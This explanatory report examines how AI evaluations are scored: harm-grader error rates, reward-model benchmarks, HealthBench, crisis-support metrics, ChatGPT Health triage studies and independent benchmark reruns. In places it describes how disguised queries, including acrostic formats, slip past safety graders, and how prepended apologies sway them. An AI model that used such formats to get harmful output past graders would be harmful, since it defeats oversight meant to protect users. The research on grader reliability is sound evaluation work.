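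| Training data | Engineers or a grader search old support replies | How much of the data is harmful or mislabelled |
| Readiness for rare dangers | Engineers write replies that could cause an explosion | Whether the filter would recognise such a reply if one appeared |

### Testing graders and rubrics

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) uses a set of stored answers to find out what graders of harmful content get wrong. The paper counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the prompt and would help someone with a harmful goal. Each harmful prompt comes with four responses that meet these conditions and eight that don't. Of the eight, three are safe (a refusal, a warning and a redirection), three answer some other prompt, one repeats the prompt, and one makes only an empty promise, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". A further harmful response serves as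 the reference answer for grading methods that need one.

A grader earns half a point on a prompt if it rates all four harmful responses above all the safe ones. It earns the other half if it also rates them above the irrelevant and useless ones, or a quarter point if they tie. The best of nearly 20 existing methods was ROUGE-1, which counts how many of the reference answer's words appear in the response. It scored 0.823 out of 1. The best language-model grader, GPT-4o with a prompt called StrongREJECT, scored 0.750. A grader that flagged everything except the safe responses would also score 0.75, because it would tie on every prompt.

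Language models recognised refusals well but mistook the empty promises for harmful answers. Even when one grading prompt told GPT-4o to treat these promises as harmless, it gave them an average score of 0.961 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 avoids this mistake because a one-line promise contains few of the reference answer's words. But it needs a harmful reference answer for every prompt, which people monitoring a live product rarely have.

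The stored answers also exposed a poor rubric. Using a five-point scale that was vague about relevance and usefulness, GPT-4o gave an average of 4.66 to responses that merely repeated the prompt. A group of harmful responses obtained with a jailbreak averaged only 4.01. Experts' verdicts on stored answers can reveal such faults before anyone relies on the scores. OpenAI used physicians' verdicts this way to check the grader for HealthBench, its test of health conversations.

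A grader that scores well on one set of stored answers won't necessarily agree with people on another. On HarmMetric Eval, a classifier from the jailbreak tool GPTFuzzer scored 0.613 and the safety filter LlamaGuard-4 scored 0.392. But on responses from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, LlamaGuard-4 matched human labels 80.6% of the time and GPTFuzzer's classifier only 74.0%. The two sets use different definitions of harm, and HarmMetric Eval deliberately includes many borderline responses.

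Evaluators can also edit stored answers to see what sways a grader. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant copied responses, adding only an apology at the start, and asked 11 language models whether the original or the copy was safer. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. In a more realistic test, which compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Graders that agreed more with people weren't necessarily harder to sway.

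A company with its own safety rules has another reason to keep its own stored answers. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports tests of 13 graders on human-labelled data in five languages. The graders mostly applied their default standard of what is unsafe, even when their instructions set out a different policy.

### Why the set needs bad answers too

Collecting only good answers and scoring each new reply by its resemblance to them would be convenient. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests a simple version of this idea, which a published detector for models with hidden misbehaviour already uses. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The score is the cosine similarity, or closeness in direction, between a response's vector and the average vector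 of the stored safe responses.

On two human-labelled collections, a randomly chosen safe response outscored a randomly chosen unsafe one 45.7% to 54.5% of the time, depending on the collection and the embedding model. Guessing would give 50%. On a third collection, labelled by language models, the figure was 35.8% to 40.5%, so unsafe responses tended to resemble the safe average more than safe ones did.

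Write $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ for the average vectors of safe and unsafe responses, all scaled to length 1 before averaging. The expected advantage of a safe response is

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2 - \mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\lVert\mu_s\rVert}.$$

This is negative whenever the unsafe average lies farther along the safe direction than the safe average. Safe examples alone can't rule that out, because they provide no information about $\mu_u$. In the boiler example, good and bad replies about a gas smell are both about gas and boilers, so resemblance may mostly reflect the topic.

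Scoring responses along the difference $\mu_s - \mu_u$ raised the success rate to between 58.8% and 73.8% on the human-labelled collections and to at least 75.4% on the other. Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses were enough for most of the improvement. But Kadadekar doesn't recommend using this score as a filter. With the cut-off set to let through about 5% of unsafe responses, the filter accepted at most 9.5% of the safe responses in one collection. The study covers only this simple rule, and more complex methods that learn from safe examples may work better.

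### How the mix of responses changes precision

A filter's precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. It depends on the filter's recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, but also on $h$, the share of all replies that are harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,r}{h\,r + (1-h)\,f}.$$

The boiler company's filter has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If half of 10,000 replies are harmful, it flags 4,500 harmful and 250 harmless ones, so its precision is about 95%. If only 1% are harmful, the same filter flags 90 harmful and 495 harmless ones, and its precision is about 15%. Stored sets often contain about as many harmful answers as harmless ones, so precision measured on them can be far higher than the filter's precision on a product that seldom gives harmful replies.

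The mix of harmful and harmless replies matters just as much when the filter is used as a grader. In the second case it flags 5.85% of replies, nearly six times the true harm rate. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting $f$ from the flagged share and dividing by $r - f$, which gives $(0.0585 - 0.05)/0.85 = 1\%$. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If the false-positive rate on the chatbot's replies is really 6% rather than 5%, the filter flags 6.84% of them and the same formula gives 2.2%, more than double the true rate.

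In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report real error rates for seven automatic graders. They wrote 538 plain queries in Chinese from an internal safety policy and produced 8,877 disguised versions with 21 methods, such as role play and encoding. Four models answered every query, giving 37,660 responses. Three language models labelled each response, and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Human experts checked 20% to 80% of the responses, with the highest share where the labelling models disagreed most. The responses are live outputs of the four answering models, so they measure how safe those models are. They also serve as stored answers for testing the graders.

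About 20% of responses to disguised queries were unsafe, compared with 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to plain queries, depending on the model. The last column below shows what precision would be if 1.8% of responses were unsafe, the average for plain queries.

| Grader | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, disguised queries | Precision if 1.8% were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% | 9% |
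| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% | 9% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 12% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% | 1% |

PolyGuard flagged safe responses more often than unsafe ones. For the other graders, the recalculated column is probably too pessimistic in places, because it assumes that error rates stay the same. On plain queries, the six graders other than PolyGuard disagreed with the labels less than 8% of the time in 40 of 42 comparisons by topic, so YuFeng-XGuard's false-positive rate on those queries must have been mostly below the 12.4% in the table.

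### Do the error rates carry over to new outputs?

Error rates can also get much worse. Two of the 21 disguises used acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful content. The seven graders caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of unsafe responses in one of these formats, and between 1.3% and 26.4% in the other. A company that had validated its filter on ordinary text would have had no warning of this. Some of the graders' other misses are disputable, however. For example, the policy counts a faithful translation of a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures as unsafe, but many people would agree with the grader that passed it.

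*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in writing style alone could raise the share of harmful responses a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results, from an audit of graders on the outputs of four open models under attack. People rated 6,642 outputs for harmfulness. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four published graders did only slightly better than guessing, although earlier validation studies had reported high agreement with people. But the labelled outputs included only those that another grader, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so accuracy on all outputs would be higher.

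By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of those flagged outputs harmful, a precision of about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.) Errors like these favour attacks that make many attempts and count as successful if the grader flags any one of them. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, 100 harmless replies would produce at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. That correction accounts for false alarms but not for harmful outputs the grader missed.

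When a product rarely fails, checking the false-positive rate on new outputs takes fairly little work. Almost all replies are harmless, so people can estimate the rate by reading only the flagged replies and counting the mistakes. Recall is harder to estimate. In the example with 1% harmful replies, only about one unflagged reply in 940 is harmful, so people would have to read thousands to find a handful of misses. Stored harmful answers therefore remain the practical way to estimate recall, and they work best if they resemble the product's actual failures.

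### Giving the grader a reference answer

Stored answers can also help a grader judge live outputs, as in reference-based grading. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 cases in which five models replied to a picture paired with a potentially harmful question or statement. Two graders, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o, tried to identify the replies that people had judged unsafe, with and without a reference answer written by a person.

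| Grader, with access to the picture | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, no reference answer | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, with reference answer | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, no reference answer | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, with reference answer | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The reference answer helped both graders find more unsafe replies and agree more with people overall. But GPT-4o also began to mark down safe replies for being brief, such as a bare "No", because the reference answers were more detailed. Dividing recall by precision gives the failure rate a grader would report as a fraction of the human one. With the reference answer, this rose from about three quarters to about 2.3 times the human rate for GPT-4o, and from just over half to about 86% for Gemini-3-Flash.

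### Do reward-model benchmarks predict better models?

A reward model scores responses so that developers can train another model on the scores or pick the best of several attempts. Benchmarks usually test a reward model on stored answers and count how often the model scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) checked whether reward models that do well on such a benchmark also do well in both uses.

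Benchmark scores predicted how well reward models pick the best of several responses. Researchers had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per question from the same language model, and the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The scores were less useful for predicting training results. When the researchers trained one language model with each of 17 reward models in turn, low scores did correspond to poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some top scorers failed to improve the language model, especially when they came from a different model lineage than the one being trained.

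When a reward model picks among attempts, the model writing them stays the same. Training changes that model, which learns to write whatever earns a high score, including responses unlike any in the benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that training uses the reward model only on the current model's outputs, so the reward model's accuracy on other answers can be misleading.

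Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers that were both good in general but differed in how well they suited a particular user. They report that scores on these pairs predict the results of selection and training better than earlier benchmarks. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on one set of stored pairs correlated at only 0.366 with the quality of the trained models, compared with 0.947 for a score that also checked the reward model's reasoning. But the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

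Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where the more accurate grader trained the worse writer. They trained some graders to reason before choosing the better of two short stories and others to answer directly. The reasoning graders were more accurate on stored pairs at every size, but the direct graders trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. A larger language model, rather than people, rated the writers. It also answered directly, so it may have shared the direct graders' preferences, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

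An audit of training data can mislead in a similar way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on an openly documented language model, used a reward model to score the stored good and bad answers in several datasets. HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the two, which suggested that the reward model could tell them apart. But when the model being trained wrote its own answers to HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward model scored them inconsistently, and the model being trained got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The released model was trained with prompts from HH-RLHF instead.

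## What do health and crisis-support evaluations grade?

Experts can contribute to a health evaluation by writing the grading criteria, writing reference answers or rating the chatbot's replies. Knowing that physicians helped build a test is therefore not enough to tell whose text was scored. OpenAI has documented two examples: HealthBench, a May 2025 benchmark of health conversations, and an October 2025 report on how ChatGPT answers people in crisis. Experts wrote ideal answers for both, but the scores OpenAI reports for its models are based on text the models wrote.

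### From a reply to a HealthBench score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes the procedure as grading model responses against the physicians' rubrics. The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next reply. A second model then judges separately whether the reply meets each criterion.

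*HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for its public re-implementation of the benchmark, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who fears needles and asks about starting insulin. A reply can earn up to 22 points: 5 for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for explaining how to cope with the needles, and 4 for sending her to her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points if it invents clinical information. A reply that covers everything but invents a test result scores 14/22, or 64%, while an accurate reply that leaves out the safety monitoring scores 15/22, or 68%. Because a HealthBench score combines these points and penalties, it doesn't measure the share of replies that are safe.

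A HealthBench score also depends on the grader. OpenAI used GPT-4.1, while Inspect Evals used the smaller GPT-4o mini on a sample of 250 conversations. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 in the original paper and 0.505 in the rerun, with a standard error of about 0.02. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.35 to 0.387. A difference of a few points between two published scores means little if they come from different graders.

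### Physicians' answers as a comparison

HealthBench's data also include "ideal completions", which are physicians' own answers to the conversations. OpenAI scored physicians' answers with the same criteria, and Inspect Evals lists the results from the paper, *HealthBench: Evaluating Large Language Models Towards Improved Human Health*.

| Who wrote the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
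| Physicians with replies from GPT-4o and o1-preview to improve | 0.31 |
| Physicians with replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 to improve | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 by themselves | 0.49 |

Grading the unaided physicians' answers and reporting the result as the models' score would have made the models look much worse than they were. In the boiler example, the same substitution hid every failure. The score of 0.48 is also hard to credit to the physicians or the model alone, because those physicians started from a model's draft. A model may account for most of the score of a "physician-written" answer, so evaluators who use such answers need to report how the physicians produced them.

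The 0.13 doesn't mean that physicians give bad advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's caveat that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. The criteria probably also make it harder for them to score well. About 39% concern completeness and 33% accuracy, so a doctor who gave the woman two correct sentences about modern needles would lose points for everything left out. In a clinic, the doctor could cover the rest when she asked.

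OpenAI's later *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison that does not rely only on a checklist. Physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared their answers with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for free users, above the physicians on every criterion, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for missing information. The physicians were still writing in an unfamiliar format, and OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result is direct evidence that an expert's answer is not necessarily the best available.

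### Which system earned the current scores

OpenAI reported scores on the original HealthBench of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. Its newer announcements use HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work such as consultations and documentation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the newer benchmark's examples come from physicians who deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

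In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 63.4% for that model on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's score is lower than GPT-5 Thinking's on the original HealthBench, but HealthBench Professional uses different, harder conversations, and its scores are adjusted for length.

The software around a model can add more to its score than the model's own lead over physicians. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 by itself scored 48.1, and the same model scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for medical staff. About 11 of the 15 points between the product and the physicians therefore came from the product's set-up, which a member of the public using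 ChatGPT would not have had.

OpenAI discloses other differences from the public product in the notes to the Astra announcement. It ran its own models in a research environment or through the API, where system prompts and tools may differ from ChatGPT's, and reported the highest score at any level of reasoning effort. It also tested the Claude models itself. When Anthropic's service blocked Fable 5.1 from answering, OpenAI had Claude Opus 5 answer instead. The 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 therefore includes some answers from Opus 5, although a customer whose software used the same fallback would get the same mixture.

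### What OpenAI measured in crisis conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists the clinicians' tasks, which included writing ideal responses, rating models' replies and giving general guidance. The ideal responses helped define what the model should do, but OpenAI's published results measure the models' outputs.

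| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grading, over 1,000 difficult conversations per topic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 27% → 92% compliant | 77% → 91% compliant |
| Experts' ratings on difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired responses (n = 677) | 52% fewer (n = 630) |
| Estimate from ChatGPT's production traffic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer non-compliant responses | 65% fewer |

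The percentages in different rows can't be subtracted from one another, because each row used different conversations and the experts compared the new model with an older one. On the automated mental health test, non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with 65% in production and 39% in the experts' comparison.

The difficult conversations also favour a new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. Suppose two chatbots are equally safe overall, but each fails on a different 5% of conversations. On a test made only of the first chatbot's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%. OpenAI's tests are less extreme, and the production estimate suggests that the improvement was real, but part of the jump from 27% to 92% may come from the choice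 of conversations. The addendum also states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so the 92% score does not mean that 8% of people with signs of psychosis get a bad reply.

In the addendum, a reply counts as compliant if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. The mental health scores there are 27.3% and 92.6%, so this is evidently the test that OpenAI's public report describes as measuring compliance with "desired behaviors". A reply can contain no disallowed content and still be much worse than what a psychiatrist would write. For self-harm, the addendum has separate scores for intent (87.4% to 93.3%) and instructions (80.5% to 89.0%). Neither matches the public report's 77% to 91%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

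The expert ratings come closer to clinical judgment, but two clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Some experts would probably reject a response that another considered ideal. Saltz and Leibowicz of the nonprofit Partnership on AI report in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) that the industry also does not agree on what counts as an appropriate response, when to escalate or how to evaluate safety. A 92% score under OpenAI's definitions therefore can't be ranked against Anthropic's scores for handling similar conversations.

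Only the production estimate covers the whole deployed system. Besides introducing the new model, OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. But the estimate is a relative change with no starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI also has to find these conversations before it can grade them. It estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. When signs are this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more ordinary messages than worrying ones, as the boiler company's filter did when few replies were harmful. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives and that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

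OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is an estimate of how many people may need help, not of how often the model fails them. Multiplying it by the 9% failure rate on the difficult self-harm test would not give a reliable count of failed users, because it would assume that ordinary conversations fail as often as the specially selected ones in the test, an assumption OpenAI warned against.

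### An independent test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions within ChatGPT, to a limited group of users on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing its web interface for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026). They collected 960 responses to 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes, which covered 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They created 16 versions of each vignette by varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks from family or friends.

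ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every response scored was a live output from the deployed product.

The 64 responses, however, came from only four vignettes about two patients. One patient had a worsening asthma attack and accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and ChatGPT Health sent this patient to the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it made no such errors in 128 responses. Including these would lower the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses real users' emergencies, because the researchers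 chose cases to stress the system rather than sampling them from actual use.

Public accounts mostly left out this detail. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. It mentions the 60 scenarios but not that four of them produced this result. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrote that the tool didn't tell patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to go to the hospital, but in fact it usually did.

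OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresented the product's real-world performance. The objection has some force, because the prompt required a letter, limited the system to the information in the message and ruled out clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that an open conversation might have produced more hedged advice. But they argue that the product was unlikely to do better in practice, because real patients would provide less complete information than the vignettes did. Bower's statement did not include a competing error rate.

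### What changed when the answer format changed

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the basic version of each vignette on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the companies' APIs because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. When the models answered in prose, two other models converted the advice into one of the four letters.

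| Wording of the case | Answer | Acceptable triage, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The original study's 51.6% pools 16 versions of each emergency, so the difference between it and the replication's 16.7% does not measure the gap between the product and the API models. On the four basic versions that the replication used, ChatGPT Health made one error, or 25%. Its overall score on the 60 basic vignettes was 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%.

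Models under-triaged the emergency vignettes more often when they answered in prose than when they had to choose a letter, with either wording, although Bower's objection might suggest that they would look safer if they could answer freely. All the prose answers that counted as errors recommended seeing a doctor the same day. With the diabetic patient, for example, the models typically recognised the likely emergency, told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and said to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so many of these answers received a C.

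Whether that advice is safe depends partly on what the patient does next. About 60% of all the prose answers to patient-style messages made escalation depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before anyone could answer. A physician who reviewed 23 responses considered 20 safe, but the sample was small and chosen for difficult cases. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, so part of the original error rate may reflect disagreement among doctors.

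Requiring a model to answer with a letter can make it look less safe, although the earlier evidence on fixed options would suggest the opposite. In a separate experiment with a differently written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose answers but never chose the corresponding letter in 25 attempts. The researchers conclude that measured accuracy depends on format. They don't claim that the format caused all the failures, because the models generated new responses for each format, and the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring.

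### Before comparing one health score with another

Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini with reasoning. OpenAI had reported a HealthBench score of 64.1% for GPT-5 Thinking mini, while in the triage study ChatGPT Health triaged 48.4% of the emergency responses correctly. Even if the two models were identical, the 16-point difference would have no clear meaning because the tests were scored differently. HealthBench gives partial credit for many qualities of a reply across 5,000 conversations, fewer than a tenth of which concern emergency referrals. The triage study scored one letter as right or wrong on four vignettes. The system prompts and tools may also have differed between OpenAI's test and the product.

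A later result shows why the choice of cases matters. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases (8%). The newer model may well be better than the one behind ChatGPT Health in January, but these results don't show that under-triage fell from 52% to 8%. The questions were different, the reference standard accepted some near matches, and four errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

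Vignettes also leave out the person asking. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses another study in which a model gave accurate triage advice by itself but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some people left out important details or misunderstood the reply, and the model sometimes focused on a single term or answered similar symptoms inconsistently. A model's score on a complete, well-organised vignette is therefore weak evidence that a worried person would end up in the right place for care.

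The product has changed too. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider US release in July, with newer models and access to health information from any ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI added that access after finding that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access to the dedicated space took place outside it. Even in January, a test of ChatGPT Health alone would have missed most of the health advice its users received from ChatGPT.

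### Safeguards that only the product has

ChatGPT Health could display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The banner is part of the product rather than the model, so an API test can't check it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective findings, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. One patient who had thought of a method was at the same risk in both versions, but the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

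These messages used the same rigid template as the triage questions, so the failure rate could differ in ordinary conversation. Still, the comparison held the template constant, and adding irrelevant test results switched the safeguard off. OpenAI's October tests of the default model could have produced perfect results without revealing this fault.

*Claude*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, examined another consumer product through its app and website. The testers used accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. They tried free and paid versions, with memory and web search on and off. Within a conversation, Claude did well, offering crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and holding its position when they pushed back.

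Opening a new chat often removed that protection. Even with memory features on, testers who had shared signs of suicidal thoughts in one conversation could start another and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give them. Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support.

That verdict doesn't contradict Anthropic's own crisis scores, which came from different models and test conversations. Common Sense Media was also judging whether the product suits teenagers, and its published summary describes patterns of behaviour without giving failure rates. Anthropic's test that continued older models' conversations measured whether Claude could recover from a bad history, but the new-chat problem arises when Claude loses a history that would have made it more careful. An evaluation that grades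 each conversation separately would pass the refusal in the first chat. It would also pass the answer in the second if the question looked harmless by itself.

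## What do outsiders find when they test the released system?

Common Sense Media had no Anthropic score on the same test to compare with its findings about Claude. Most outside testers rerun a benchmark for which the developer has already published a result, and they usually run it through the API. The triage researchers used ChatGPT Health itself, and OpenAI checked its own forecasts against real traffic, but these are exceptions.

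Suppose the boiler company reports that 96% of its chatbot's replies are acceptable, and a consumer group measures 90%. If the group put the same questions to the same chatbot, with the same settings and grader, the six-point gap must come from chance or a mistake. If the group instead tested a newer version of the chatbot with different questions, its 90% may still be a good measurement of the current product, but nobody can tell how much of the gap each change caused.

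### Same model, similar test

The research institute Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA science test, with scores from its own runs. For each developer, it used the strongest model it had tested this way.

| Model | Published score | Independent score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
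| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence for any single model. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap of up to about 4 to 6 points could go undetected. The average is more informative. For the seven models whose developers had published scores, those scores were higher by 1.1 points on average. Mistral hadn't published one, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the seven-model average runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, so general inflation of more than about three points is unlikely on this test. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers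 had raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

At least one model outside the table is an exception. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Its own runs use an empty system prompt, so when its score matches a developer's, this shows that outsiders can reproduce the number through the API, but not that a chat product with its own instructions would do as well.

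GPQA is also easy to repeat. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they varied between runs with identical settings. Scores depended more on which company hosted the model. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and one didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort correctly, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. These faults come from the hosting service rather than the model, but the hosts' customers get them too.

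Even the rule for reading an answer can change a score. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, at first rejected multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Once it accepted them, its overall index for Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The index for the larger Llama 4 Maverick rose by only one point.

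### Better tools and more time to think

An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The gap can be much larger. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and at 63% with the standard one. The organisation, model and benchmark were the same, so the harness accounts for the difference of about 37 points, though the difference can't be attributed to any single tool within it. Customers could expect something like the higher score on such tasks if their harness is equally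 good, but should expect less if they connect the model to simpler software.

A published score can come from a setting that isn't for sale. While revising its Astra announcement in September 2026, OpenAI raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Fortune that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was looking into restoring the 5.5% score, which came from a level they could buy.

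The same announcement shows how much a score on a small test can change when the model stays the same. Within about a day, OpenAI's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 problems, two of them public. The three percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the 41 private problems. A difference of four problems therefore produced a drop of nearly ten points, which would look like a weaker model in a chart.

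### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

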